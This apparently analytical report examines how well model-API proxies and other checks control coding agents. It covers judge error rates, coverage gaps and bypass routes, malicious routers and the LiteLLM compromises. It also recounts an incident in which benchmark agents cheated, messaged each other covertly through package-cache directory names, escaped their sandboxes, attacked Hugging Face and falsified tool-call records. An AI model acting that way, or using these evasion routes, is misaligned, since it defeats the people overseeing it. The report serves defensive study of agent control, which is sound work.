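Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker with two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first flagged. Both read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped,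 adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action; a request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise a force push.

Yang and colleagues tested the same kind of checker on vaguer requests, such as one to delete old files without saying whose. The checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. On this evidence, they could hardly distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones, usually because they lacked information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding them appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. When the researchers added one sentence specifying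 the files' owner, environment and project, the same checkers approved 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked 2% to 3% of the permitted ones.

The wording of a rule also affects the error rate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 models that return probabilities without generating text, and two ordinary models, on invented tool calls. With one-sentence rules, the eight best models blocked 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule cut the share from 30.6% to 4.8% for one model, Jev, which also detected more hazards and answered in about 120 milliseconds. Beno works for a company that sells a policy engine of this kind.

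| Judge and test | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's two stages, staff traffic (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's checker, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| Jev, one-sentence rules (Beno) | 10.7% | 30.6% |
| Jev, rules with examples (Beno) | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Model judge, rogue agents (*StepShield*) | 4.6% | 5.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the judges. But they show that error rates depend at least as much on how clearly the rule is stated as on the model. An organisation with three definite rules can expect fewer errors than one that asks a judge to stop anything the user wouldn't want.

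Even a clear rule doesn't help when the text doesn't show what the command does, as with `check.sh`. Wu and colleagues paired 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a destructive tool with 102 otherwise identical tasks in which the tool is safe. Judges that read only text tended to block both versions or neither. A strict judge cut the harm from 72% to 18%, but it also blocked 62% of the safe versions.

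### When harmful calls are rare

How much a 1% false alarm rate matters depends on how many calls are harmless. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about network intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits such a system.

Take a hypothetical organisation whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, 5 of them harmful. Its proxy detects 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

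```
correct alerts  =     5 × 0.95  =   4.75
false alarms    = 9,995 × 0.01  =  99.95
all alerts                      = 104.70

share correct   = 4.75 / 104.70 =   4.5%
```

The proxy raises about 105 alerts a day, and fewer than 5 of them are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one correct alert every four days. For half of the alerts to be correct, the proxy would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,100 harmless calls.

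Published figures are often based on much higher rates of harm than the hypothetical day's 0.05% of calls. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of its model judge's alerts would be right if 8.1% of cases were rogue. On the hypothetical day, the same judge would raise about 560 false alarms and fewer than 5 correct alerts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumed a rate of 8%. Even at that rate, none of the models it tested caught at least three quarters of the bad cases while getting at least 70% of alerts right.

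The usual remedy is a second check on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second has the same error rates, and the proxy blocks only if both agree:

| Arrangement | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 4.51 | 1 | 82% |
| Both must agree, second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.51 | 50 | 8.3% |
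| Either is enough, independent errors | 4.99 | 199 | 2.4% |

If the two checks err independently, the second removes 99 of the 100 false alarms, but missed harmful calls nearly double, from one every four days to one every two days. Anthropic's two stages show the same trade-off in practice.

The third row is often closer to what happens. Two checks are independent only if a call that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second, and checks that read the same text tend to fail on the same calls. Yang and colleagues found that using stronger models didn't reduce the misses of Codex's or Qwen Code's checker, because the same rule was still missing. When Beno cut off very long actions after 16 KiB, ten different models all went from detecting every hazard to detecting 65.2%, so adding a second model from another company would not have helped. A second check helps most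 when it has different evidence, such as the code server's record of which branch changed.

People also seem to be worse at catching the dangerous commands that an automatic checker misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic checker stopped 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, but they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the checker's.

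The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. A reviewer who receives 105 alerts a day, 100 of them wrong, is likely to develop the same habit of letting nearly everything through.

### What refusals do to useful work

If the hypothetical proxy blocks whatever it flags, it stops 100 harmless calls a day. Assuming errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate means that a job with six tool calls, such as the billing fix, has about a 6% chance of at least one wrongful block, and a job with 100 calls has a 63% chance. At Anthropic's measured rate of 0.4%, the longer job still has a 33% chance.

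How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent can do next. Claude Code gives the model the reason for a denial and tells it to find a safer way, and Anthropic reports that a false alarm then usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a denial. Each false alarm would be more disruptive with a proxy that ends the job with a text refusal.

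Wu and colleagues measured how much approval systems reduce the work an agent completes, using 682 coding tasks that each included a way to cause harm. With no approval step, the agent finished 57.4% of the tasks safely and caused harm in 19.7%. With each of four existing approval systems in the same set-up, it finished between 44.7% and 53.1% safely and caused harm in 15.0% to 18.8%. A model called TS-Guard had the worst tradeoff, lowering safe completion by nearly 13 percentage points and harm by about 1 point. The loss of completed work might be smaller on ordinary tasks, which don't all include a way to cause harm.

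*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern on safe tasks for agents with a physical or simulated body. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks. It completed 59.2% with a guardrail that wrongly flagged 2.7% of instructions, and 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8%.

Like Schneider's monitors, a proxy that only blocks can't add a step that the agent skips. *SudoBench* (2026) counts these missing calls separately from the forbidden calls that a check can stop.

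An agent whose call is blocked may try again in another form. If a check catches 95% of harmful calls and the agent makes three independent attempts, at least one gets through about 14% of the time. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), one model attempted a violation in 82% of runs under one kind of pressure, but violations took effect in only 41%. Counting only the violations that took effect would miss half of the runs with an attempt, so the proxy should log every blocked call for someone to review.

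## Actions and model calls that never cross the proxy

A judge's error rate applies only to the calls that reach it. In the `check.sh` case, the push goes straight from the laptop to the code server, so the proxy can prevent it only by withholding the earlier reply that requests the script. The proxy can't prevent actions that no reply triggers, or those triggered by a reply from a model on another connection. These cases violate the fourth premise, which is that every model call crosses the proxy and that withholding a reply prevents the action.

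### Fifteen routes from a decision to its effect

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of an agent's actions a control checks. They list 15 action paths, the ways an agent's decision can take effect. They started from what real harnesses do. The researchers and two AI models each proposed a list, reviewed the others' lists and settled on a final version, which may still omit some paths.

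They then compared every path with eight designs. A path counts as checked if its channel passes through the control, and as prevented if something else, such as a network filter, blocks it. For some pairs the answer depends on how the organisation has wired things up. Counting the entries in their matrix gives these totals:

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
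| No enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with forced egress | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

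A plain HTTP gateway checks only the calls that travel to a tool server over HTTP. If the organisation also routes its local tool servers through the gateway, the number of checked paths rises to three. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks gives the organisation more detail about calls it already checks, but doesn't add any paths.

Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool inside the harness carries out itself
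- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler or container service
- processes that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The entry for file operations in Toyoda and colleagues' matrix is debatable. It puts these operations beyond the harness's permission checks and gives Claude Code's own read, write and edit tools as an example, but in manual mode Claude Code asks the user before most edits.

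A control in the kernel checks nearly everything, but with much less information. It receives file paths, network addresses and the history of each process, but not the task or the name of the tool. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

### What the guardscope runs measured

To test the matrix, Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with a real harness called Pi. They replayed the same 15 actions each time, without a model, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. Before each run, the control had to block one forbidden action, because a control that was still starting up would otherwise have looked like one with poor coverage.

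Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A gateway combined with permission checks checked all seven tool-server calls but none of the other eight.

ActPlane, the kernel tool by Zheng and colleagues, missed all seven tool-server calls but checked seven of the eight other actions. It killed one of those seven, a new process, as it started. The action it missed among the eight was a network message of a type that its hooks don't cover. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions. Used together, the two set-ups would have left only the network message unchecked.

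The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool-server calls over HTTP, tool-server calls over local pipes, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The entries for schedulers, background processes and sub-agents are based only on analysis. The runs gave the same counts on different processors, as did the plain gateway with a second harness.

Toyoda and colleagues stress that "checked" means only that the action passed through the control, which may still make the wrong decision or none. Shaw found an example while sending identical cases through four interception points that share one policy service. In 1,865 comparisons, three of the points gave the same decisions and records as the fourth, a wrapper in the agent's code. But when a tool call contained a very large whole number, the hook in the coding agent never consulted the policy service, even though it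 was on the action's path. With the default setting, nothing then stopped the call, and only a counter of missing evidence went up.

### What a proxy can stop at the request stage

guardscope puts model-only proxies in the class with no enforcement because of where actions run. But a harness can't execute a tool call it never receives, so a proxy that withholds a reply containing `git push origin main` still prevents the push.

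guardscope's method could probably measure this too. It already confirms a refusal by checking that the kernel sensor recorded no trace of the action, and that test would work just as well for a tool call that a proxy removed.

The table below reassesses the paths for a proxy that holds each reply until it has decided whether to release it. This assessment is an inference from how each path begins, not a finding by Toyoda and colleagues. It assumes that all of the agent's model calls cross the proxy.

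| Path | What the proxy could withhold (inferred) | What stays out of reach (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | The tool call | Nothing further |
| File or network operation by a built-in tool | The tool call, such as an edit | Operations that the harness starts by itself |
| Command in a subprocess | The command | Whatever the program then does |
| Direct network connection | A command that names the connection | A connection that a script opens |
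| Request to a local helper program | The command that contacts the helper | What the helper does next |
| Calls to tool servers over HTTP, pipes or other local channels (three paths) | The tool call | What the server does with it |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | The outer call | The inner call |
| Delegation to a sub-agent | The call that starts the sub-agent | The sub-agent's actions, unless its replies also cross the proxy |
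| Job for a scheduler | The command that submits the job | The job when it runs |
| Background process | The command that starts it | Everything it does afterwards |
| Effects that the harness derives from ordinary text in a reply | The text, if the proxy can parse that harness's format | Instructions that the proxy takes for prose |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Usually nothing | A request that the harness sends unprompted |
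| Request from a tool server to the harness | Usually nothing | The request, unless it leads to a new model call |

On 13 of the 15 paths, a model reply usually comes first, and the proxy can withhold it. These 13 include four of the five paths that escape every other design below the kernel. This is a considerable advantage of the API boundary that guardscope's classification does not account for.

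The count overstates what the proxy can do, though. The proxy has one opportunity to block an action, before anything has run, and can judge it only by the text of the request. A control in the kernel has another opportunity each time the program opens a file or a connection. Blocking a reply also doesn't undo the effects of an earlier one. If the billing agent has already started a program that reruns the tests whenever a file changes and pushes the result if they pass, that program would continue to push even if the proxy blocked every later reply.

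Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a proxy of this kind. SafeAgents sits on the model connection and removes forbidden tool calls before the agent receives them. They compared it with OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a running tool can use. The agent had six tasks that contained planted instructions and two ordinary tasks, and attempted each task twice in every set-up:

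| Set-up | Attacks that caused harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Proxy only | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with a program outside the sandbox sending approved requests | 2 of 7 | 4 of 4 |

The totals differ because Singh and Srinivasa did not score 12 runs in which the proxy's model judge failed to return a usable verdict. A later replay suggested that the judge had run out of tokens. If all the unscored runs had ended in harm, the figure for the proxy alone would be 8 of 12.

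In one attack, the agent wrote to a protected file under another name. The proxy allowed the write because it had only the name in the tool call. The sandbox applied its rule to the file itself and blocked the write.

The sandbox also stopped the agent from uploading a status report, which was part of its job. To restore the upload, the researchers let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests. Nothing on this new route checked the content, and the program delivered a secret file in encoded form in both runs of one attack. The researchers conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization." The experiment is small and uses a single model, so the individual rates mean little, but it shows how a request can look harmless in the traffic and still do damage on the machine.

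### Models on the agent's own hardware

The other half of the premise is that the agent can't get its instructions from a model the proxy isn't connected to. The most self-contained alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the model runs on the laptop, requests and replies never leave the machine.

Such models are not far behind the best commercial ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the gap on its index of model capability had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from the same month, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

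The strongest open models run on company servers, not laptops. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) chose GLM-5.2 as the best model that a company could host itself in July 2026. The model scored 51 on a general index, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the gap might be longer in practical use.

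Results on actual work are more uneven. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model running on the researchers' own hardware completed a software task under all four test conditions in most of the harnesses listed. It needed about 17,000 tokens with the leanest harness, an amount the paper describes as practical on a single workstation, but could use 2.4 million with a wasteful one. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) found that local models could reproduce researchers' data-preparation scripts reasonably well, but the best of them needed high-end consumer hardware.

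In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 handed small coding tasks to compressed models with about 30 billion parameters. In one study, the smaller model's code passed hidden tests in 12 of 15 sessions under one arrangement and 14 of 15 under another. On a second set of tasks, the compressed models ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. One succeeded in 12 of 45 sessions and another in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 working alone succeeded in all 45. Strict formatting rules explain part of the drop. Of 36 answers that failed only because the model had renamed some parameters, 19 contained working code.

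So a model on a good laptop is still an unreliable programmer, but breaking the billing agent's rules takes much less skill than fixing its test. Pushing to the main branch takes one command, which a weak model can write. If a stronger model has already put that command in a script, the script can run without a second model.

A local model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so anyone who inspects the laptop would notice it. An organisation that wants its developers to use local models can put a proxy in front of them, as Singh and Srinivasa did in their experiment. However, the proxy can't monitor a local model that nobody has connected to it.

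### Other accounts and sub-agents

A developer can also bypass the proxy simply by using a personal account. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* summarises Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026), which found that 47% of generative AI users in organisations still used personal accounts, either exclusively or alongside company tools, though reliance on them had fallen. The average organisation recorded 223 incidents a month in which someone sent sensitive data to an AI application. Akamai reports that nearly half of enterprise AI interactions go through personal accounts.

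Netskope and Akamai both sell security products, and neither figure is specific to coding agents. The share for agents could be lower, because heavy use is expensive and employers normally pay for it, or higher, because developers tend to install their own tools. An organisation would still be unwise to assume that its proxy receives every model call just because it has told everyone to use the proxy.

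If a developer runs the harness on a personal account, the requests usually go directly to the provider. A network filter may not help, because both accounts use the same server and the filter can't tell them apart without decrypting the traffic. Requests can also bypass the proxy by accident, because its address is a setting in the harness, and a new laptop or a second harness without that setting connects directly to the provider.

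Comparing the provider's bill with the proxy's log would reveal direct calls on the organisation's own account. It wouldn't reveal calls on anyone else's.

A proxy can similarly miss what sub-agents do. In guardscope's matrix, most designs check a sub-agent's actions only if it shares the parent's dispatcher or inherits its controls. For a model-API proxy, the sub-agent must inherit the proxy's address. Suppose the billing agent starts a different vendor's coding agent to write documentation, and that agent has its own key and connects directly. The proxy then receives the command that started it and any result returned to the parent, but none of the tool calls in between. A tool server may also call a model of its own. In the proxy's traffic, a tool that summarises a document with another company's model looks much like one that reads the document from a disk.

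The proxy could refuse commands that start another agent, if it recognises them. This would be a reasonable default for an organisation that allows only one approved harness. It would be a nuisance for developers who use several agents together, and it wouldn't catch an agent started from inside a script.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used an approved internal service to reach each other and, eventually, the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research.

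OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit specified flaws in software. The company started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, an agent realised that it could leave messages for other agents in the names of directories in Artifactory's cache. Wijk and colleagues explain that this took only the permissions needed to install packages, and that Artifactory wasn't designed to isolate its users from one another.

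By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory.

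A rule based on destinations would have allowed the messages, since OpenAI had approved Artifactory. To notice the problem, a monitor would have had to interpret the directory names or recognise that package installers don't normally create thousands of directories.

The agents in this incident ran inside OpenAI's research environment, without the cyber safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI applies in production, so the incident was not a test of a model-API proxy. It still helps show what checking messages can achieve, because the agents requested their actions through tool calls and their reasoning was often explicit. OpenAI later ran its automatic review on a set of the agents' runs and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those runs because it already knew they were part of the incident.

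Some agents also set up programs that waited until the agent had submitted its task, then sent information about the scorer back to the other agents. No control on the model's replies could have stopped these messages, because the agent was no longer running and there were no replies left to withhold.

Agents also found a way to falsify the record of their actions. They eventually broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that executes tool calls. An agent could then appear to run one command while the system ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should print "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

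Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible in the transcripts. But the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts and can't rule out having missed more careful falsifications.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. However, Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These findings conflict unless the transcripts differ from the logs that OpenAI means.

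This kind of falsification is worse for a proxy than a missing log entry, because if the software that executes tool calls no longer runs what the model requests, the proxy can approve every command correctly and still have no control over what happens. This is much less likely on the billing agent's laptop than in a system full of agents trying to hack software. But agents have now done it, so a control that depends on the harness to execute the approved command has to allow for it.

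Other kinds of monitoring produced warnings. On June 27, a security tool detected port scanning during an earlier compromise of Artifactory. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The alert that led to the discovery of the July attack came on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

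### The coverage ceiling

However good its judge, a proxy can't stop more harm than its coverage allows. Suppose 40% of harmful effects arise outside the proxy, meaning that no withheld reply would have prevented them. Then a perfect judge stops at most 60%:

```
share of harm stopped = coverage × detection

perfect judge              0.60 × 1.00 = 60%
good judge                 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%
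good judge, more coverage  0.80 × 0.95 = 76%
```

Replacing the good judge with a perfect one gains three percentage points, while keeping the good judge and raising coverage from 60% to 80% gains 19. An organisation in this position would do better to find the missing model calls than to buy a better classifier.

Even 60% is too high, because some covered harm leaves no evidence in the messages. The push inside `check.sh` counts as covered because withholding the command would have prevented it, but even a monitor that read the traffic perfectly would have had no reason to withhold it. If a quarter of the covered harm leaves no evidence, the ceiling drops to 45%.

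The 40% is an illustration, and guardscope can't supply the real figure because it counts paths, which don't carry equal traffic. A coding agent might do nearly all its work through shell commands, which are a single path, so a control on one path in 15 could cover most of what the agent does or almost none of it. To estimate the real figure, an organisation would have to find harmful effects in records that don't depend on the proxy, such as the code server's history, and check how many began with a reply in the proxy's log.

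The share can also change once the proxy starts blocking. If a third of the harmful acts that a perfect judge blocks then succeed by a route outside the proxy, the proxy prevents 40% of the harm instead of 60%. This matters most for an agent that keeps trying to finish its task after a refusal, or one that follows an attacker's instructions. An agent that breaks the rule about the main branch by mistake will often correct itself when the proxy refuses the push, so the original coverage is probably a fair estimate for such mistakes.

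## The proxy as a security risk

Raising coverage sends more traffic through the proxy, so an attacker who takes over the proxy gains more. The fifth premise is that the organisation can trust the proxy, which depends on who operates it, what software it runs and who can read its logs.

### What a decrypting proxy holds

Suppose the billing agent prints the secrets file in its second tool call. Because each request repeats the history, the database password passes through the proxy in five of the job's seven requests. It ends up in the proxy's memory, and usually in its log, along with the source code, the developer's instructions and every command the agent asked for. The proxy also holds the organisation's credential for the provider. An intruder on the proxy gets every developer's work, rather than just the one developer's work they would get from a laptop.

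Central logging harms privacy even without an intruder. Administrators can read what each developer asked for, including abandoned ideas and mistakes, and tool results may contain customer data that the administrators have no other reason to see. Thorough oversight makes this worse, since reviewers may need records from weeks ago to explain what a script did. Storing metrics without content, as PayPal does, avoids much of the problem but gives reviewers too little information.

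In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) advises people who log their own agent traffic to remove secrets first. This works for passwords that software recognises, but not for a customer's complaint that a developer has pasted into a prompt. An organisation could also encrypt each logged conversation and require two people to open it.

A hostile proxy can change a tool call as well as read it, and TLS doesn't prevent this because the proxy is an endpoint of both connections. If the proxy changed the branch name in the billing agent's push, the harness would receive a correctly formatted reply and run the altered command. The proxy's log could still show the original command, so reviewers would probably blame the laptop.

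An organisation with its own OpenAI account could partly check the proxy by fetching a sample of its stored responses over a direct connection and comparing them with what the harness ran. Someone who buys access from a reseller can't do this, because the account belongs to the reseller.

### Malicious routers in use

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers ran a sandboxed agent through each router, executed every tool call that came back and watched for its effects. They also planted credentials whose use they could detect.

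| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put an attacker's command or software package into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers passed on its first 50 requests without tampering, so a short test would have missed it. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the count of nine is a minimum.

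The sample covers the cheap end of the market, mostly Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. It excludes enterprise services, so it provides little evidence about company gateways. But a developer who uses a personal account to avoid the company's proxy may well end up using a router like those in the sample.

Customers also can't tell how many routers their traffic crosses, because resellers buy from other resellers. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's routing services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran its tool calls without asking for approval, so a hostile relay could have run commands just by inserting them.

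None of the four agent programs that Liu and colleagues tested checked whether a reply was genuine. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what agents did with altered replies, using 400 malicious samples on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra safeguards, all four had a defence success rate of 0%. Some samples also rewrote the model's explanation to match the inserted action, so a reviewer looking for a mismatch between the two would not find one. Permission lists and review by a second model helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

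Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a client can install by itself, using synthetic examples:

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block commands that use unlisted sites or packages | Stopped all ordinary attacks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands | Attackers who knew about the check got past it every time |
| Flag unusual tool calls | Flagged 89% of simple attacks and about half of the evasive ones | Flagged 6.7% of harmless calls |
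| Keep a tamper-evident log | Shows afterwards which sessions a router handled | Prevents nothing |

They conclude that no client-side control can currently prove that a router left the provider's reply unchanged. This is right, but some controls don't need that proof, such as a code server that refuses pushes to the main branch.

They propose that providers sign each reply, including the tool call and a one-time number from the client, so the harness can check the signature before running anything. They found no major provider that does this. Guan (2026) proposes a similar signed object that would fit into existing API formats. A signature wouldn't protect secrets, since a router reads those in the request before it reaches the provider.

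Signatures would also complicate legitimate oversight. A proxy that replaces a forbidden tool call with a refusal changes the signed reply, so the harness would reject the refusal as it would an attack. The organisation could have its own proxy sign refusals and set the harness to accept both signatures, but then whoever controls the proxy could forge refusals, though that is a much smaller power than forging commands.

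### The LiteLLM compromise

An honest operator can still run malicious software. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway and Python library that gives programs one interface to many model providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software.

The attackers began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give the company's account in *Security Townhall Updates*. The build process installed Trivy without pinning its version, so it picked up a compromised release. The scanner shared an environment with the publishing steps, where LiteLLM stored long-lived PyPI credentials. The attackers could use those credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code contained no malicious code, so a customer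 could not have detected the attack by reviewing it.

In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) reproduces the official advisory. The malicious code searched files and environment variables for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to an outside server. It also installed a program that contacted another server for further instructions.

The attack used a poisoned software package and did not intercept proxy traffic. It affected machines that installed the package, including those that used only the library and not the proxy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran the proxy from its official container image weren't affected, because the image pinned specific package versions.

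Some later accounts are less clear about this. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes malicious code in LiteLLM's request pipeline with access to every request and response. One malicious file was part of the proxy server, and the backdoor could have fetched code to read traffic, but neither LiteLLM's notice nor the advisory reports that it did.

LiteLLM says the attack exposed users for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's window fits the downloads better, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every install fetched a malicious version. The download count can overstate the number of victims, because an automated build can install the same package many times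 a day.

In August 2026, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reported a much larger estimate, by the security company CloudSEK, of 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. The pipeline figure looks like a count of files, because eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of stolen data with 433,909 files, of which 118,829 came from build machines.

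SOCRadar, another security company, found that 95% of the affected organisations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. They were therefore first exposed through the wider Trivy compromise, which had begun five days earlier. The remaining 125 or so first appeared after the LiteLLM upload, though some of the others may have lost more credentials through LiteLLM.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a master key in a file that the company had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. The malicious package was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. The attacker was soon testing which AI models the stolen cloud accounts could use. This time, using the official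 container image didn't by itself protect users, because the release pipeline also published the compromised release to LiteLLM's container registries, as Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious packages in both attacks. But waiting delays security fixes, and LiteLLM needed an urgent one in August. Crosley describes a flaw that let any authenticated user make the proxy send its provider credentials to an address the user chose. The billing agent's harness is such a user, since it holds a credential for the proxy. An agent that obtained the provider's credential this way could call the model directly, bypassing the proxy. So running the proxy on a separate machine isn't enough to make it tamper-proof, as a reference monitor must be.

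### A relay that its operator cannot read

The AEGIS design, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, removes the router operator's access to the traffic. A small relay handles the messages inside an enclave, an area of the computer that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The rest of the router, including accounts and billing, runs outside the enclave.

The client needs evidence that the enclave contains the right program. The hardware provides this by attestation, a signed statement that includes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact program the enclave loaded. AEGIS uses it as follows:

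1. The operator publishes the relay's source code, build instructions and measurement, signs them, and records them in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The client, or someone the client trusts, reviews the code, rebuilds it and confirms that the result has the published measurement.
3. At the start of each session, a helper program on the client's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. It checks the hardware's signature, the measurement, and that the statement belongs to this connection and is fresh.
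4. Only if every check passes does the helper send the request.
5. The host selects a provider account. It can choose only among destinations built into the measured program, so it can't redirect the request to an address of its own.
6. The relay forwards the request body unchanged, returns the reply unchanged, and reports token counts to the host for billing.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Xie and colleagues compare AEGIS with an existing enclave gateway whose clients verify a signature after the reply arrives. By then the client has revealed its request, and a coding agent may have acted on the first part of a streamed reply.

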